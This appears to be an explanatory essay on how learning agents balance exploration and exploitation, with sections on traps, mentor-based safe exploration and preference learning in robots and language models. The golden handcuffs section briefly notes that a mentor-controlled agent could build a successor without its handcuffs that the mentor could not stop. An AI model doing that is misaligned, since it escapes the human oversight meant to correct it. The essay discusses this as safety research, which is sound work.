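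Thompson sampling succeeds because it leads the agent to evidence against false hypotheses. If the agent draws a hypothesis that predicts too much reward, it acts on that hypothesis, gets disappointing results, and gives the hypothesis less weight. A hypothesis that predicts too little reward, such as that a person hates curry, is harder to get rid of, because an agent that acts on it never orders curry and so sees nothing to contradict it. But the true hypothesis always keeps some probability, so the agent occasionally draws it, or one that recommends similar actions. The agent then orders curry, and the person likes it more than the pessimistic hypothesis predicted.

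The Bayes-optimal agent instead looks for the single plan with the best average over all its hypotheses. A hypothesis with 8% of the probability can lose to the others every time and so never affect what the agent does. Under Thompson sampling it decides 8% of the choices. (Leike gives this argument as an intuition that is easy to make precise when nothing happens by chance. His proof for environments with chance uses different tools.)

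An agent with this guarantee can still keep making mistakes forever. Leike gives an example in which a worthless path might become valuable at any time, and checking takes two steps. After the first step, a fully informed agent would turn back, but a Thompson sampling agent has committed to a hypothesis and takes the second step too. With a discount factor of 0.9, this loses at least 0.045 on a scale where 1 is the highest reward forever. The agent makes this mistake infinitely often, although less and less frequently.

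The proof also assumes that the true environment is on a known, countable list of hypotheses and starts with a probability above zero. Thompson sampling therefore doesn't fix a misspecified model. The assistant considered only two hypotheses, that someone drank tea on 80% of mornings or on 30%, when the true rate was 60%. With odds of 6,200 to 1 in favor of 80%, it would act on the 30% hypothesis about once in 6,200 mornings, but it would be acting on a false belief every morning.

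### Agents that seek information

Some agents explore because they expect to learn something, whether or not the knowledge will bring more reward. They measure learning by information gain, which is how much they expect their beliefs to change. Settling a question with two equally likely answers gains one bit. A trial that settles whether someone loves the new dish gains 0.97 bits if the assistant initially puts the probability at 40%, 0.40 bits at 8%, and 0.011 bits at 0.1%.

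BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore designed, switches between exploring and exploiting:

1. Work out the most information that any plan could be expected to gain over the effective horizon.
2. If this is above a threshold, follow that plan for the whole horizon.
3. Otherwise, take one Bayes-optimal step.
4. Lower the threshold slightly and repeat.

Suppose the threshold at lunch $t$ is $1/\sqrt t$ bits. An assistant that gives the new dish an 8% chance tries it at about the seventh lunch. One that gives it a 0.1% chance waits for about 7,700 lunches, or 21 years. A confident agent still explores eventually, because the threshold falls below the amount left to learn.

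BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that its average shortfall over time goes to zero, if its horizon doesn't grow too quickly. Inq, another information-seeking agent, has a stronger guarantee. It explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from plans of various lengths, rather than using a threshold. If it discounts the future at a constant rate, then with probability one the gap between its value and the best achievable value goes to zero, not just the average gap. Lattimore and Hutter had proved that no deterministic agent can achieve this in every computable environment.

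Cohen and colleagues explain why both agents explore less over time. If the prior contains finite uncertainty, there is only so much information to gain, so opportunities to learn a lot become rarer. By the time the agent exploits, it has roughly accurate beliefs about where every course of action would lead, including those it doesn't take.

Leike notes that an agent that seeks unpredictable observations gets distracted by noise. It would keep watching coin flips even though they teach it nothing. Seeking information gain avoids this mistake, but information gain doesn't measure how useful the information is. If the assistant is equally unsure whether someone loves the new dish and which side of the bed they sleep on, each answer provides one bit, even though only the first could lead to a better lunch. An assistant that explored like BayesExp would therefore ask many questions that don't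 help it serve anyone, and exploring everything can also do lasting harm.

If the agent becomes completely certain of something false, some of these methods stop exploring. Thompson sampling draws the same hypothesis every time, and BayesExp and Inq stop because the expected information gain is zero. Random trials and upper confidence bounds are cruder, but they keep exploring because they depend on counts and past results rather than on a posterior. They still need accurate information about whether the person enjoyed lunch, which an assistant rarely gets.

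### When a learner can simply exploit

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) note in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* that exploration can be wasteful and risky for the current user, takes extra engineering, and may be impossible when users make the choices. They study a greedy learner, which finds the reward function that best fits its data and chooses the best option under that function.

This can fail after the assistant has tried each of the two dishes just once. The better dish has a 40% chance of disappointing and the worse one has a 50% chance of pleasing, so there is a 20% chance of both. The better dish then has an average of 0, while the worse dish's average always stays above 0, so the assistant never orders the better dish again.

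Slivkins and colleagues found the exact condition under which a greedy learner avoids getting stuck on a worse option, and call it self-identifiability. The condition holds if choosing any worse option often enough to learn exactly how good it is would show the learner that it isn't the best, given what the learner already knows about the problem.

For example, suppose the assistant knows that the two dishes' success rates add up to 110%. If it keeps ordering the worse dish, it learns that the dish pleases the person 50% of the time. The other dish must then please them 60% of the time, so the assistant switches. An assistant that doesn't know the sum may believe the other dish pleases them only 40% of the time. Slivkins and colleagues call a false belief like this a decoy, because it makes the worse dish look best and correctly predicts every result the assistant will see while ordering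 that dish.

They prove that if the condition holds and the list of possible reward functions is finite and includes the true one, the greedy learner's regret grows only logarithmically. If the condition fails, a learner that starts with one trial of each option has some chance of forever choosing the option that is best under a decoy. This chance may be very small, so a greedy learner could still do well most of the time.

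They also show that the successes are not due to greed. When the condition holds, any algorithm succeeds if it avoids options whose value it has already worked out and knows not to be the best. Harrison and colleagues' short-sighted seller fails even this seemingly weak requirement, because the uninformative price it kept charging was not the best under either demand curve. A greedy seller would pick the curve that fitted better and charge the best price for it. Sales at that price differ between the curves, so the seller would soon learn which curve was right.

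#### How often the condition holds

The condition seems to be rare when the same options are always available. Slivkins and colleagues show that decoys exist in almost all cases of several standard models. These include one where an option's value is a weighted sum of its features, and one where similar options have similar values.

Greedy learners can do much better when circumstances vary. Suppose a person's enjoyment of a dish is a weighted sum of features such as how spicy, sweet and filling it is, and the dishes on offer change from day to day. If the dishes vary enough, and independently of one another, the assistant learns every weight however it chooses what to order, so it doesn't need to explore deliberately.

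But suppose only one dish ever contains coriander, and the assistant wrongly believes that the person hates coriander. The assistant never orders that dish, so it can't discover its mistake, however much the other dishes vary. Varied circumstances also aren't enough if the model assumes only that similar dishes have similar values, because the assistant then learns little about a dish from trying very different ones.

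An assistant may not need to explore if it has a simple, correct model of a person's tastes and sees a wide variety of situations. Getting the model right is the harder part. An assistant that assumes enjoyment rises or falls steadily with the amount of chilli has a simple model, but seeing more varied menus won't make that model correct for someone who likes a medium amount.

### Leaving exploration to other people

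An assistant can also learn from what other people try. Banihashem and colleagues model customers who arrive one at a time, read every earlier review of two products, choose the one that looks better to them, and leave a review. Each customer chooses only once, so none has a reason to try the product that looks worse just to help later customers.

If customers pick the product with the higher average rating, there may be a substantial chance that none of them ever picks the better product. When the products are close in quality and each starts with $N$ reviews, this chance is at least of the order of $1/\sqrt N$, so 100 times as many initial reviews lowers this limit only by a factor of ten. Pessimistic customers, who mark products down for uncertainty, do no better.

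Customers who use Bayes' rule can fail in the same way if they are short-sighted. Banihashem and colleagues prove this for customers with independent beliefs about the two products. They also prove a general failure result for customers who can learn about one product from reviews of the other. This result holds even if the products' true quality is drawn from the distribution the customers believe in. In the lunch example, even an assistant with an accurate prior always orders the usual if it optimizes only for today's lunch, so people who would love the new dish never find out.

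If even a small fraction of customers are optimistic, scoring products by an upper confidence bound with a large enough $\eta$, they try the better product often enough for everyone else to learn from its reviews that it is better. With a constant fraction of extremely optimistic customers, regret grows only logarithmically, the same rate as if everyone explored.

A company with many assistants could copy this by having a few of them explore and sharing the results. The people those few served would eat most of the bad lunches and get little of the benefit, which Slivkins and colleagues say people may consider unfair. This objection is weaker when an assistant explores for one person over many years, because the person who eats the bad lunches also gets the better ones later. Sharing results also helps only to the extent that people have the same tastes. In Banihashem and colleagues' work,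 all customers have the same chance of enjoying each product, so one customer's review is as informative as another's. Other people's reviews may mislead an assistant whose user has unusual tastes, and it will have to explore more itself.

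## What if exploring can do lasting harm?

An assistant that explores too much when choosing lunch wastes some meals but does little other damage. Other mistakes do harm that lasts much longer. If the assistant serves peanuts to someone with an allergy that nobody knew about, or deletes the only copy of their photographs, it learns something about that person but may never get a chance to use what it learned.

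In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, studied decisions to make irreversible changes, such as building on a natural area. They showed that people who expect to know more later will make such changes too readily if they average over the possible consequences and treat the average as certain. That calculation leaves out option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open until they know more.

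### Waiting before an irreversible change

Suppose the assistant looks after the garden of someone who has just moved house, and the assistant is deciding whether to cut down an old tree. A buyer wants the timber this year and would pay an amount worth 3. From next year, having no tree is worth 10 if the person likes a sunny garden and −10 if they miss the tree. Keeping the tree is worth 0. The assistant thinks the probability that the person will prefer a sunny garden is 0.6. After a year in the house, the person will know which they prefer and will tell the assistant.

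| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Fell the tree now | 3 + 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 5 |
| Wait, learn what the person prefers, then decide | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |
| Wait, then decide without having learned anything | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |

Waiting to learn is best, even though it gives up the money for the timber. The option to learn is worth 6 − 2 = 4. An assistant that ignored what it would learn by next year would compare 5 for felling the tree with 2 for keeping it, and would fell it.

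If the assistant could put the tree back without loss, it should fell the tree now. It would gain 3, see whether the person missed the tree, and restore it if they did, for an average of 3 + 6 = 9. Felling would then be a trial, like ordering the new dish. Felling the tree permanently reveals just as much about the person, but by then the assistant can no longer act on what it learns.

More uncertainty makes waiting more attractive. Suppose the later outcomes were 20 and −25 instead of 10 and −10. Their average is still 2, so felling now is still worth 5, but the value of waiting to learn rises to 12. If the later outcome were certain to be 2, felling now would be worth 5 and waiting only 2. Uncertainty about the tree is therefore a reason for the assistant to wait, even though uncertainty about the new dish was a reason to try it.

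The size of the possible benefit doesn't affect the choice between felling now and waiting to learn, because the assistant gets that benefit either way. It should fell the tree now only if the 3 from the timber exceeds the expected harm from a mistake. That harm is 0.4 × 10 = 4, so it should wait. To fell the tree now, it would have to be more than 70% sure that the person wanted sun, or more than 97% sure if a mistake did 100 of harm instead of 10.

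These thresholds protect the person only if the assistant's confidence is accurate. With 100 at stake, an assistant that is 98% sure when it should be 60% sure cuts down the tree, and the person ends up 37 worse off on average than if it had waited. Waiting is also worthwhile only if the assistant is likely enough to learn something from it. If there is a probability $q$ that the person will have made up their mind by next year, waiting is worth $2+4q$, which is more than 5 only if $q$ is above 75%.

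### Why thorough explorers fall into traps

A trap is a bad situation that an agent can't get out of. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in the long run, it does as well as one that knew its environment. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal eventually falls into any trap that stays within reach.

The theorem has three main assumptions. First, the agent must be asymptotically optimal in every environment that a computer could simulate, and nobody resets it after a mistake. Second, in the true environment, no course of action ever leads to nearly perfect rewards from then on, which Cohen and colleagues call the "No Heaven" assumption. Third, the trap must stay within reach, so that some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan has at least a certain chance of setting it off.

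The argument goes as follows.

1. Suppose the agent carries out the dangerous plan only a limited number of times, say four.
2. Imagine another world that behaves exactly like the true one until the fifth attempt, and then gives perfect rewards forever.
3. The agent never makes a fifth attempt, so it sees the same things and does the same things in both worlds.
4. In the imagined world, it could have perfect rewards whenever the situation recurs. It keeps getting clearly less than that, because the true world has no heaven. So it isn't asymptotically optimal in the imagined world.
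5. This contradicts the first assumption, so the agent must repeat the plan without limit.
6. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is at most 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

The agent can avoid the trap only if the trap goes out of reach. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent with no way left to destroy itself must have lost most of its abilities. They also prove a version of this result for agents whose shortfall only has to vanish on average. Those agents fall into any trap that they keep getting chances to reach at a steady rate.

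The proof of the good enough effect used a similar imagined world to show what an agent might miss if it stopped exploring. Here, the agent isn't allowed to miss anything in any world, so it has to keep taking the risk. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he would never find out. An asymptotically optimal agent in his place would have had to jump. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for a Bayes-optimal agent to decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

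The theorem doesn't establish how soon the agent will fall into the trap, and its attempts may become extremely rare. The theorem also relies on the agent taking absurd possibilities seriously, such as a world where a fifth serving of peanuts brings an allergic person lasting bliss. The argument wouldn't apply to an agent that could dismiss such worlds, but the agent would need grounds for deciding which to dismiss.

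It can't always get those grounds by trying actions out. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two untried actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. No agent can guarantee a good result without another source of information.

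### Learning without the trial

The assistant could ask the person what they want from the garden. If they already knew, asking today would be better than waiting a year, because the assistant could still sell the timber if they wanted sun. Asking would then be worth 0.6 × 13 = 7.8, compared with 6 for waiting. But someone who has never spent a summer there may not know.

The assistant could also watch a mentor, someone it trusts to act safely. A mentor can protect it even from dangers the mentor couldn't name. Cohen and colleagues point out that some very dangerous sequences of actions are so complicated and unfamiliar that people may never carry them out, even though they wouldn't recognise the danger if they saw it. Copying the mentor would keep the assistant from starting such a sequence, even though it might have got permission for every step by asking.

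Sometimes the assistant can run a reversible test, such as tying back the branches for a week to see whether the person enjoys the extra light. It would learn less from this than from felling the tree, since people may like the light and still miss the tree. The assistant also needs to know which actions it can undo. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes an earlier proposal to learn this from the order of events. An agent that has seen many whole eggs become omelettes, and never the reverse, can infer that it shouldn't break an egg to find out whether someone wants an omelette. However, the method has no formal guarantee of good performance.

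Finally, the assistant can reason from similar cases. Plaut, Zhu and Russell make this precise with an assumption they call local generalization. Let $x$ be the present situation, $x'$ an earlier one, $m(x)$ what the mentor would do in $x$, and $\mu(x,a)$ the chance that action $a$ avoids catastrophe in $x$. They assume that

$$\big|\,\mu(x,m(x))-\mu(x,m(x'))\,\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

where $\lVert x-x'\rVert$ is the distance between the two situations and $L$ is a constant. So if the mentor's advice came from a very similar situation, following it now adds very little risk.

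Much depends on what counts as similar. A doctor would probably treat a 3 mm spot on an X-ray like a 3.1 mm one, but this would be a mistake if the risk jumped at 3 mm. Two curries can look and taste nearly the same even if only one contains an ingredient that could kill someone.

### What mentors can guarantee

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more about the world or about how the mentor behaves. If the true environment and the mentor's way of acting are both among its hypotheses, and its effective horizon doesn't keep growing, its chance of deferring goes to zero and it eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

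Mentee was tested on a grid of 100 squares, where falling into a trap meant a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps and outperformed both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. But the theorem shows only that Mentee's exploration is safe, so Mentee could still walk into a trap while exploiting a false belief.

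#### How much an agent has to ask

Plaut, Zhu and Russell study an agent's chance of getting through a series of decisions without a catastrophe. The agent never sees how risky its actions were, and learns only by asking a mentor what to do. They first prove that if the share of decisions the agent asks about shrinks as the number of decisions grows, then in the worst case its chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 100%, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided one.

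This happens because small risks add up. In the worst case, knowing the right action in one small range of situations doesn't help the agent find the right action in the next, so it has to guess wherever it hasn't asked. If each wrong guess has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, an agent that makes half a million wrong guesses has a more than 99% chance of causing at least one.

The result is much better if the mentor's rule comes from a known family simple enough to learn from ordinary examples. The agent usually does what it thinks the mentor would do. It asks the mentor at random now and then, and also whenever the situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the agent is considering. The random questions keep its mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations keeps each mistake small. As the number of decisions grows, the share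 on which the agent asks goes to zero, and so does the total chance of catastrophe the agent adds to the mentor's own.

In this method, the agent asks when a situation is unfamiliar, even if it is sure of its answer. This helps when the agent has a false theory of what someone wants, since the theory may leave it with no doubts. The method gives less protection in situations that only look familiar.

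In 2025 Plaut and colleagues extended the result to agents that must also earn rewards, in a world where some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the agent. They run the agent and the mentor separately from the same starting point and compare their total rewards, so an agent that falls into a trap counts as worse than the mentor at every later step. Asymptotic optimality would not penalize it for this. They prove that the agent's average shortfall per step and the share of steps on which it asks the mentor both go to zero.

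These guarantees can take a very long time to become useful. If describing a situation takes $n$ numbers, the share of steps on which the agent asks falls roughly like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ as the number of steps $T$ grows. Ignoring constant factors, an agent that takes a million steps asks on about 3% of them when $n$ is 1, and on about 53% when $n$ is 10. A person's circumstances would take far more than ten numbers to describe. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is.

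Most of these results guarantee only that the agent will do about as well as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues describe a stronger 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy, in which the agent can eventually do as well as possible if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. But her proof covers only a finite number of situations, and in practice it also needs a finite list of hypotheses.

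#### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a way to make an agent wary of anything new. The agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from a novel plan and possibly a lot to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the value the agent expects falls to −1 or below.

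For example, let $h$ be the probability that the agent gives to receiving $-L$ at every step from now on. The value it expects is then at most

$$(1-h)\times 1+h\times(-L)=1-(L+1)\,h$$

If $L$ is 999, the mentor takes over whenever $h$ is at least 0.2%. The agent's prior covers every computable environment, so the agent can't rule out that some new kind of event will trigger the penalty.

Mentors also take over at random, though less often over time, so that the agent can learn from them. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, over $T$ steps, the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$. That is about 10,000 in a million steps if we ignore constants. With their settings and a discount factor of 0.9, these random handovers would still put mentors in control about 19% of the time around the millionth step, and about 3% around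 the billionth.

They also prove that if $L$ is large enough, the agent never causes a given type of event until a mentor has caused it, provided that a short computer program can recognise the event. For each extra bit in the program, $L$ has to double. So the guarantee needs a much larger $L$ to cover complicated kinds of harm than simple ones, and raising $L$ makes the agent more timid.

This resembles the dogmatic prior that kept an assistant ordering the usual forever, except that here a mentor can order something new, and after enough precedents the agent may do so too. But Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may never achieve anything beyond all its mentors. It could also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor that took over afterwards might be unable to stop that successor.

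### When there is nobody to ask

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent that has no mentor but can always do nothing. In each round, it sees a situation and either abstains, which is worth 0, or follows a policy it already has. Following the policy is worth at most 1, but the possible loss has no limit. When the agent abstains, it learns nothing about what the policy would have done.

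The agent can still learn because similar situations have similar results. Suppose someone likes a mild curry, which is worth 0.5 to them, and each extra level of heat changes the curry's value by at most 1. A curry one level hotter is then worth −0.5 at worst, while one ten levels hotter could be worth −9.5. The agent can risk trying one level hotter, and it may learn from the result whether to go further.

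Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar case, and stops acting in any part of that region where the evidence shows acting does harm. The region is larger when the agent has more rounds ahead. If the situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution, the average regret per round goes to zero. An agent that always acts in the first round, however strange the situation, can have an infinite expected loss.

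Caution can't help if every situation is very unfamiliar. The agent then has no safe place to start, and Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee average regret that goes to zero. An agent that always abstains may miss a reward of 1 in every round, but acting even once may cause an enormous loss.

### Are bandits the wrong model?

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, objects to using bandit models to predict how a capable AI would explore, because such an AI could often learn about an option without choosing it. Lava glows and gives off heat, so an agent that has seen a campfire can guess that lava is dangerous without stepping in it. If it needed to be sure, it could throw in a twig. Dearnaley concludes that bandit models are about as informative about such an agent as models of insects are about a human scientist.

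He is right about bandits whose options are unrelated. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 2% chance that a person is allergic to both walnuts and pecans, and a 0.5% chance that they are allergic to walnuts alone. If the person reacts to a walnut, the chance that they are allergic to pecans rises from 2% to 80%, so the assistant avoids pecans without ever testing them. An assistant that treated the two nuts as unrelated would still think pecans were 98% safe. But a bandit's options can be related. Liaw and Plaut's model is a bandit, and its agent learns about danger from similar cases.

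The objection also doesn't affect the most general results, because the good enough effect, the dogmatic prior and the theorem about traps all apply to agents that consider every computable environment, including ones where glowing things burn. An asymptotically optimal agent that understood lava perfectly well would still have to step into it eventually. Dearnaley could reply that no sensible agent would explore like that, and Cohen and colleagues would probably agree.

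A Bayes-optimal agent doesn't have to enter traps, but its reasoning doesn't guarantee its safety either. Ebtekar and Cohen note that its prior determines whether it avoids traps or heads into them. For example, peanuts belong to the same plant family as beans and lentils. An assistant that classified foods by family could infer from years of safe lentil soup that peanuts were safe for this person too, and its added confidence would make it more dangerous.

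Dearnaley also argues that an agent shouldn't just choose the plan with the highest average value, because it has often overestimated that plan. If 100 plans are all really worth 0 and the agent's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking plan will seem worth about 2.5. He recommends judging plans by the low end of what they might be worth, and looking for ways to test the promising ones safely and with few resources.

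An agent with an accurate prior doesn't need the extra pessimism, because it would already lower its estimates to allow for such errors. The assistant with the tree preferred to wait just by averaging, because its average included the value of what it would learn. The pessimism is useful when the agent's probabilities are wrong, but that is also when the agent is most likely to overlook a danger entirely. Unlike lava, which gives off heat, a box of letters from someone's late mother has no obvious warning sign. It looks much like a box of waste paper, so an assistant clearing out the attic has no reason to ask about it unless it suspects that the box might matter.

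## What happens in systems that learn people's preferences?

Researchers have built robots and language models that learn what people want by asking them. Most of the experiments use simulated people, because researchers know exactly what a simulated person wants and can check whether the system has learned it. But simulated people often choose exactly as the system assumes, so researchers learn less from these experiments about what happens when a model of people is wrong.

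### When should a robot stop asking?

A robot can learn someone's preferences by showing them two ways of doing a task and asking which is better. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, give a rule for choosing the questions and for stopping. Their robot assumes that the person's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from obstacles. It asks the question $Q$ with the highest

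$$I(\omega;q\mid Q)-c(Q)$$

where $I$ is the number of bits that the answer $q$ is expected to reveal about the weights $\omega$, and $c(Q)$ is a penalty for the person's time and effort. When even the best question scores below zero, the robot stops.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that this is the best time to stop if the aim is to maximize the information gained minus the penalties. On average, a question reveals no more after other questions have been answered than it would now, so if no single question is worth asking, no series of questions is either. Measuring information by its effect on decisions is different. In the earlier example, learning whether someone liked chilli was worth nothing unless the assistant also asked about coconut. The answer about chilli would still provide 0.99 bits, however, so this robot might well ask.

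The lunch question that people answer correctly 88% of the time provides 0.45 bits if the assistant gives the new dish a probability of 0.4, but 0.15 bits if that probability is 0.08 and 0.002 bits if it is 0.001. With a penalty of 0.1 bits, the assistant asks in the first two cases but not in the third. The rule therefore builds in the premise that a confident agent stops exploring. It uses only the agent's own probabilities, so the assistant stops asking even if its estimate of 0.001 is badly wrong.

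The formula also favours questions that people can answer. With an older method, someone might have to choose between a robot arm moving at 4.9 metres per second and one moving at 5.1. Under that method, no question scores higher than one with two identical options.

In four simulated tasks, with 100 randomly chosen reward functions, the new method learned faster than the older one, and the stopping rule ended the questions close to the best time. But Bıyık and colleagues had first tuned the penalty on other simulated people so that the robot would stop roughly when its estimates levelled off. That required knowing those people's true preferences, which a designer wouldn't know for real customers.

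Other studies involved 15 people in simulated tasks and 12 people with a real robot. People found the new questions easier, and in the two simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. Everyone answered 15 questions from each method, so these studies didn't test the stopping rule.

### Helping someone cook

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a robot that helps someone cook without being told the recipe. A language model suggests dishes that fit what the person has said and done, and the robot gives each a probability. It asks a question when

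$$H(g)>C(t)\,\log n$$

Here $H(g)$ is the entropy of the robot's belief about the dish, $n$ is the number of plausible dishes, and $C(t)$ is the penalty for interrupting. The penalty is high just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum.

Since $H(g)$ is at most $\log n$, the robot asks when its uncertainty is above a certain fraction of the maximum. For example, if two dishes remain and the lowest penalty is 0.5, the robot stops asking once it is about 89% sure of one of them.

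This threshold doesn't depend on how bad a mistake would be. The robot would act at 89% whether the two dishes differed only in their dressing or one of them contained peanuts. The rule also counts all of the robot's uncertainty, including uncertainty that an answer couldn't remove, so the robot could keep questioning someone who always said "whatever's easiest".

Once the robot has decided to ask, it picks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most, but it assumes for simplicity that every answer is equally likely. This assumption can mislead a confident robot. At a probability of 0.08, the lunch question would reduce the assistant's uncertainty by 0.15 bits on average. If the assistant treated both answers as equally likely, it would expect the question to increase its uncertainty by 0.13 bits, and it might skip a question that could have exposed a mistake.

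Ghose and colleagues tested the robot in 967 simulated cooking sessions, in which the person's recipe took about 23 steps on average. The table gives results for the smaller of the two language models they used.

| What the robot knows beforehand | Best guess is right, without questions | Best guess is right, with questions | Mistakes per session, without questions | Mistakes per session, with questions |
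|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list of recipes | 57.5% | 75.2% | 4.90 | 4.10 |
| The 30 possible recipes | 62.5% | 64.0% | 1.92 | 1.64 |
| The recipes and many ways of making each | 68.4% | 95.0% | 0.12 | 0 |

Without a list of recipes, the robot asked about two questions per session. Even when it asked none, the right dish was among its top three guesses 98% of the time, so its main problem was ranking the dishes rather than identifying the right one as a possibility. After asking questions, it still ranked the wrong dish first about a quarter of the time.

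Questions helped much less when the robot knew the recipes but had no data on how people make them. So besides a complete list of hypotheses, the robot needs to know what people with each goal tend to do. In the last row, it had learned this from 300,000 example sequences and needed only 1.2 questions per session to avoid every mistake.

A wrong guess in these sessions wasted a few steps. Ghose and colleagues also assumed that the person never changes their mind about the dish, which favours a robot that asks early and then stops. They tried the robot with three real people, too few to show how often it would be wrong in an ordinary kitchen.

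### Asking less from day to day

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, study household robots that help simulated people over five to nine days. The robot makes 12 decisions a day. Before each one, it can ask what the person is trying to do, or what specific help they need. The main version learns when to ask from these rewards, where $c$ is the penalty for a question:

| | Acting without asking would be wrong | Acting without asking would be right |
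|---|---|---|
| Robot asks | $1-c$ | $-c$ |
| Robot acts without asking | $-1$ | $1$ |

Let $p$ be the probability that acting without asking would be wrong. Acting is then worth $1-2p$ on average, and asking is worth $p-c$. So, for a single decision, the robot should ask only if

$$p>\frac{1+c}{3}$$

If $c$ is 0.1, the system should act without asking whenever it is at least 63% sure. Even with no penalty for asking, it should ask only when the chance of a mistake is above one in three.

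The person would probably want the robot to ask more often than the training rewards encourage. Suppose right help is worth 1 to the person, wrong help is worth −1, and each question subtracts 0.1. If the person always answers correctly, the robot should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 5%. The training rewards set a much higher threshold because they give no credit for right help that follows an unnecessary question. A robot can therefore act on a doubtful guess because of how its designers scored it, even if its estimate of the chance of a mistake is accurate.

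Robots that could ask questions generally did better than robots that couldn't, and the gains were clearest in the harder of two kinds of task, where the robot got no written description of what the person was doing. The robot trained on the rewards above often asked a lot at first and less as its record of past days grew. Another version, trained to weigh the harm of a mistake against the penalty for asking, did the same. This fits the premises that evidence makes an agent confident and that a confident agent explores less.

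Asking more questions didn't always help. A version that followed two worked examples asked most often, and its frequent interruptions partly explain its high accuracy on tasks. Two versions that reasoned step by step before deciding often asked too little and acted while still unsure what the person wanted.

He and colleagues score each robot by its accuracy divided by one plus the number of questions per decision. A robot that is right 90% of the time and asks a question at every other decision scores 0.6. One that never asks and is right 65% of the time scores 0.65, even though it makes more than three times as many mistakes. One version that asked too little scored well on several days, despite its lower overall accuracy.

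These experiments can't show whether a confident mistake would last, because a robot that wrongly decides not to ask still gets corrected. After each decision, a simulated judge checks whether the robot's guess matched what the person needed, and the trained versions learn from these checks at the end of the day. Real people don't usually review everything an assistant did that day, and the premise that nothing corrects a wrong belief applies to assistants without such a review.

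### Choosing what to ask about a language model's answers

Developers often train language models by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. They train a *reward model* to predict these choices, then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Usually the two answers are random samples from the language model. Researchers call sampling this way passive exploration.

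*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an agent would learn people's preferences faster if it was better at choosing which answers to compare. For each prompt, a small language model wrote 100 answers, and the agent chose two for comparison. A larger model trained on people's choices then picked between the two, in place of a person.

The best agents estimated their own uncertainty by training ten small networks on the same choices and checking where the networks' predictions differed. If all ten predict that people will choose the first answer half the time, the agent has a confident estimate that opinion is evenly divided, and one more choice would change it little. If five predict 10% and five predict 90%, the agent's estimate of what people prefer is uncertain, and asking would help.

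The most successful agent used a form of Thompson sampling to pick two answers that each had some chance of being the best. With about 3,000 comparisons, it matched an agent that had explored passively and used 30,000. Another agent, which always chose the pair it was most uncertain about, did very well early on but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept learning about answers it had already found to be poor.

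One prompt shows how uncertainty can help an agent correct a mistake. The simulated person preferred one answer to another 57.5% of the time. An agent without uncertainty estimates predicted less than 50%, and it was still wrong after 40,000 comparisons across all prompts. The agent that used Thompson sampling also predicted less than 50% for a time, but its range of plausible values still included higher figures, and it eventually reached the right conclusion. This supports the premise that a wrong belief can persist if an agent doesn't look for evidence against it. But it is only one example, and the mistake was small, since the simulated person would have chosen the other answer 42.5% of the time.

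When asked the same question twice, the simulated person gave the same answer only about 62% of the time. Dwaracherla and colleagues compare this to asking a group of people who disagree. A reward model trained on such choices could estimate the group's average preference with high certainty and still provide little information about any one member's preferences.

#### A larger test

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with nine billion parameters. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers, and the agent chose the pair on which 100 small networks disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 simulated choices, the model did as well as one trained on 200,000 in the usual way, where developers collect all the choices before training the language model.

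Asking someone whether they prefer "Positive." or "Positive sentiment." as the label for a comment reveals almost nothing about what they think of the comment. In one of Asghari and colleagues' examples, the networks' outputs differed least for that pair and most for "positive" and "Neutral", which have different meanings.

The tenfold saving came partly from choosing better pairs and partly from updating the language model after every batch of choices. A version of the new method that updated the model just as often but picked its pairs at random also did much better than the usual method. Asghari and colleagues expect a thousandfold saving after a million choices, but that figure comes from extending fitted curves far beyond their data, to the point where the usual method would need a billion choices.

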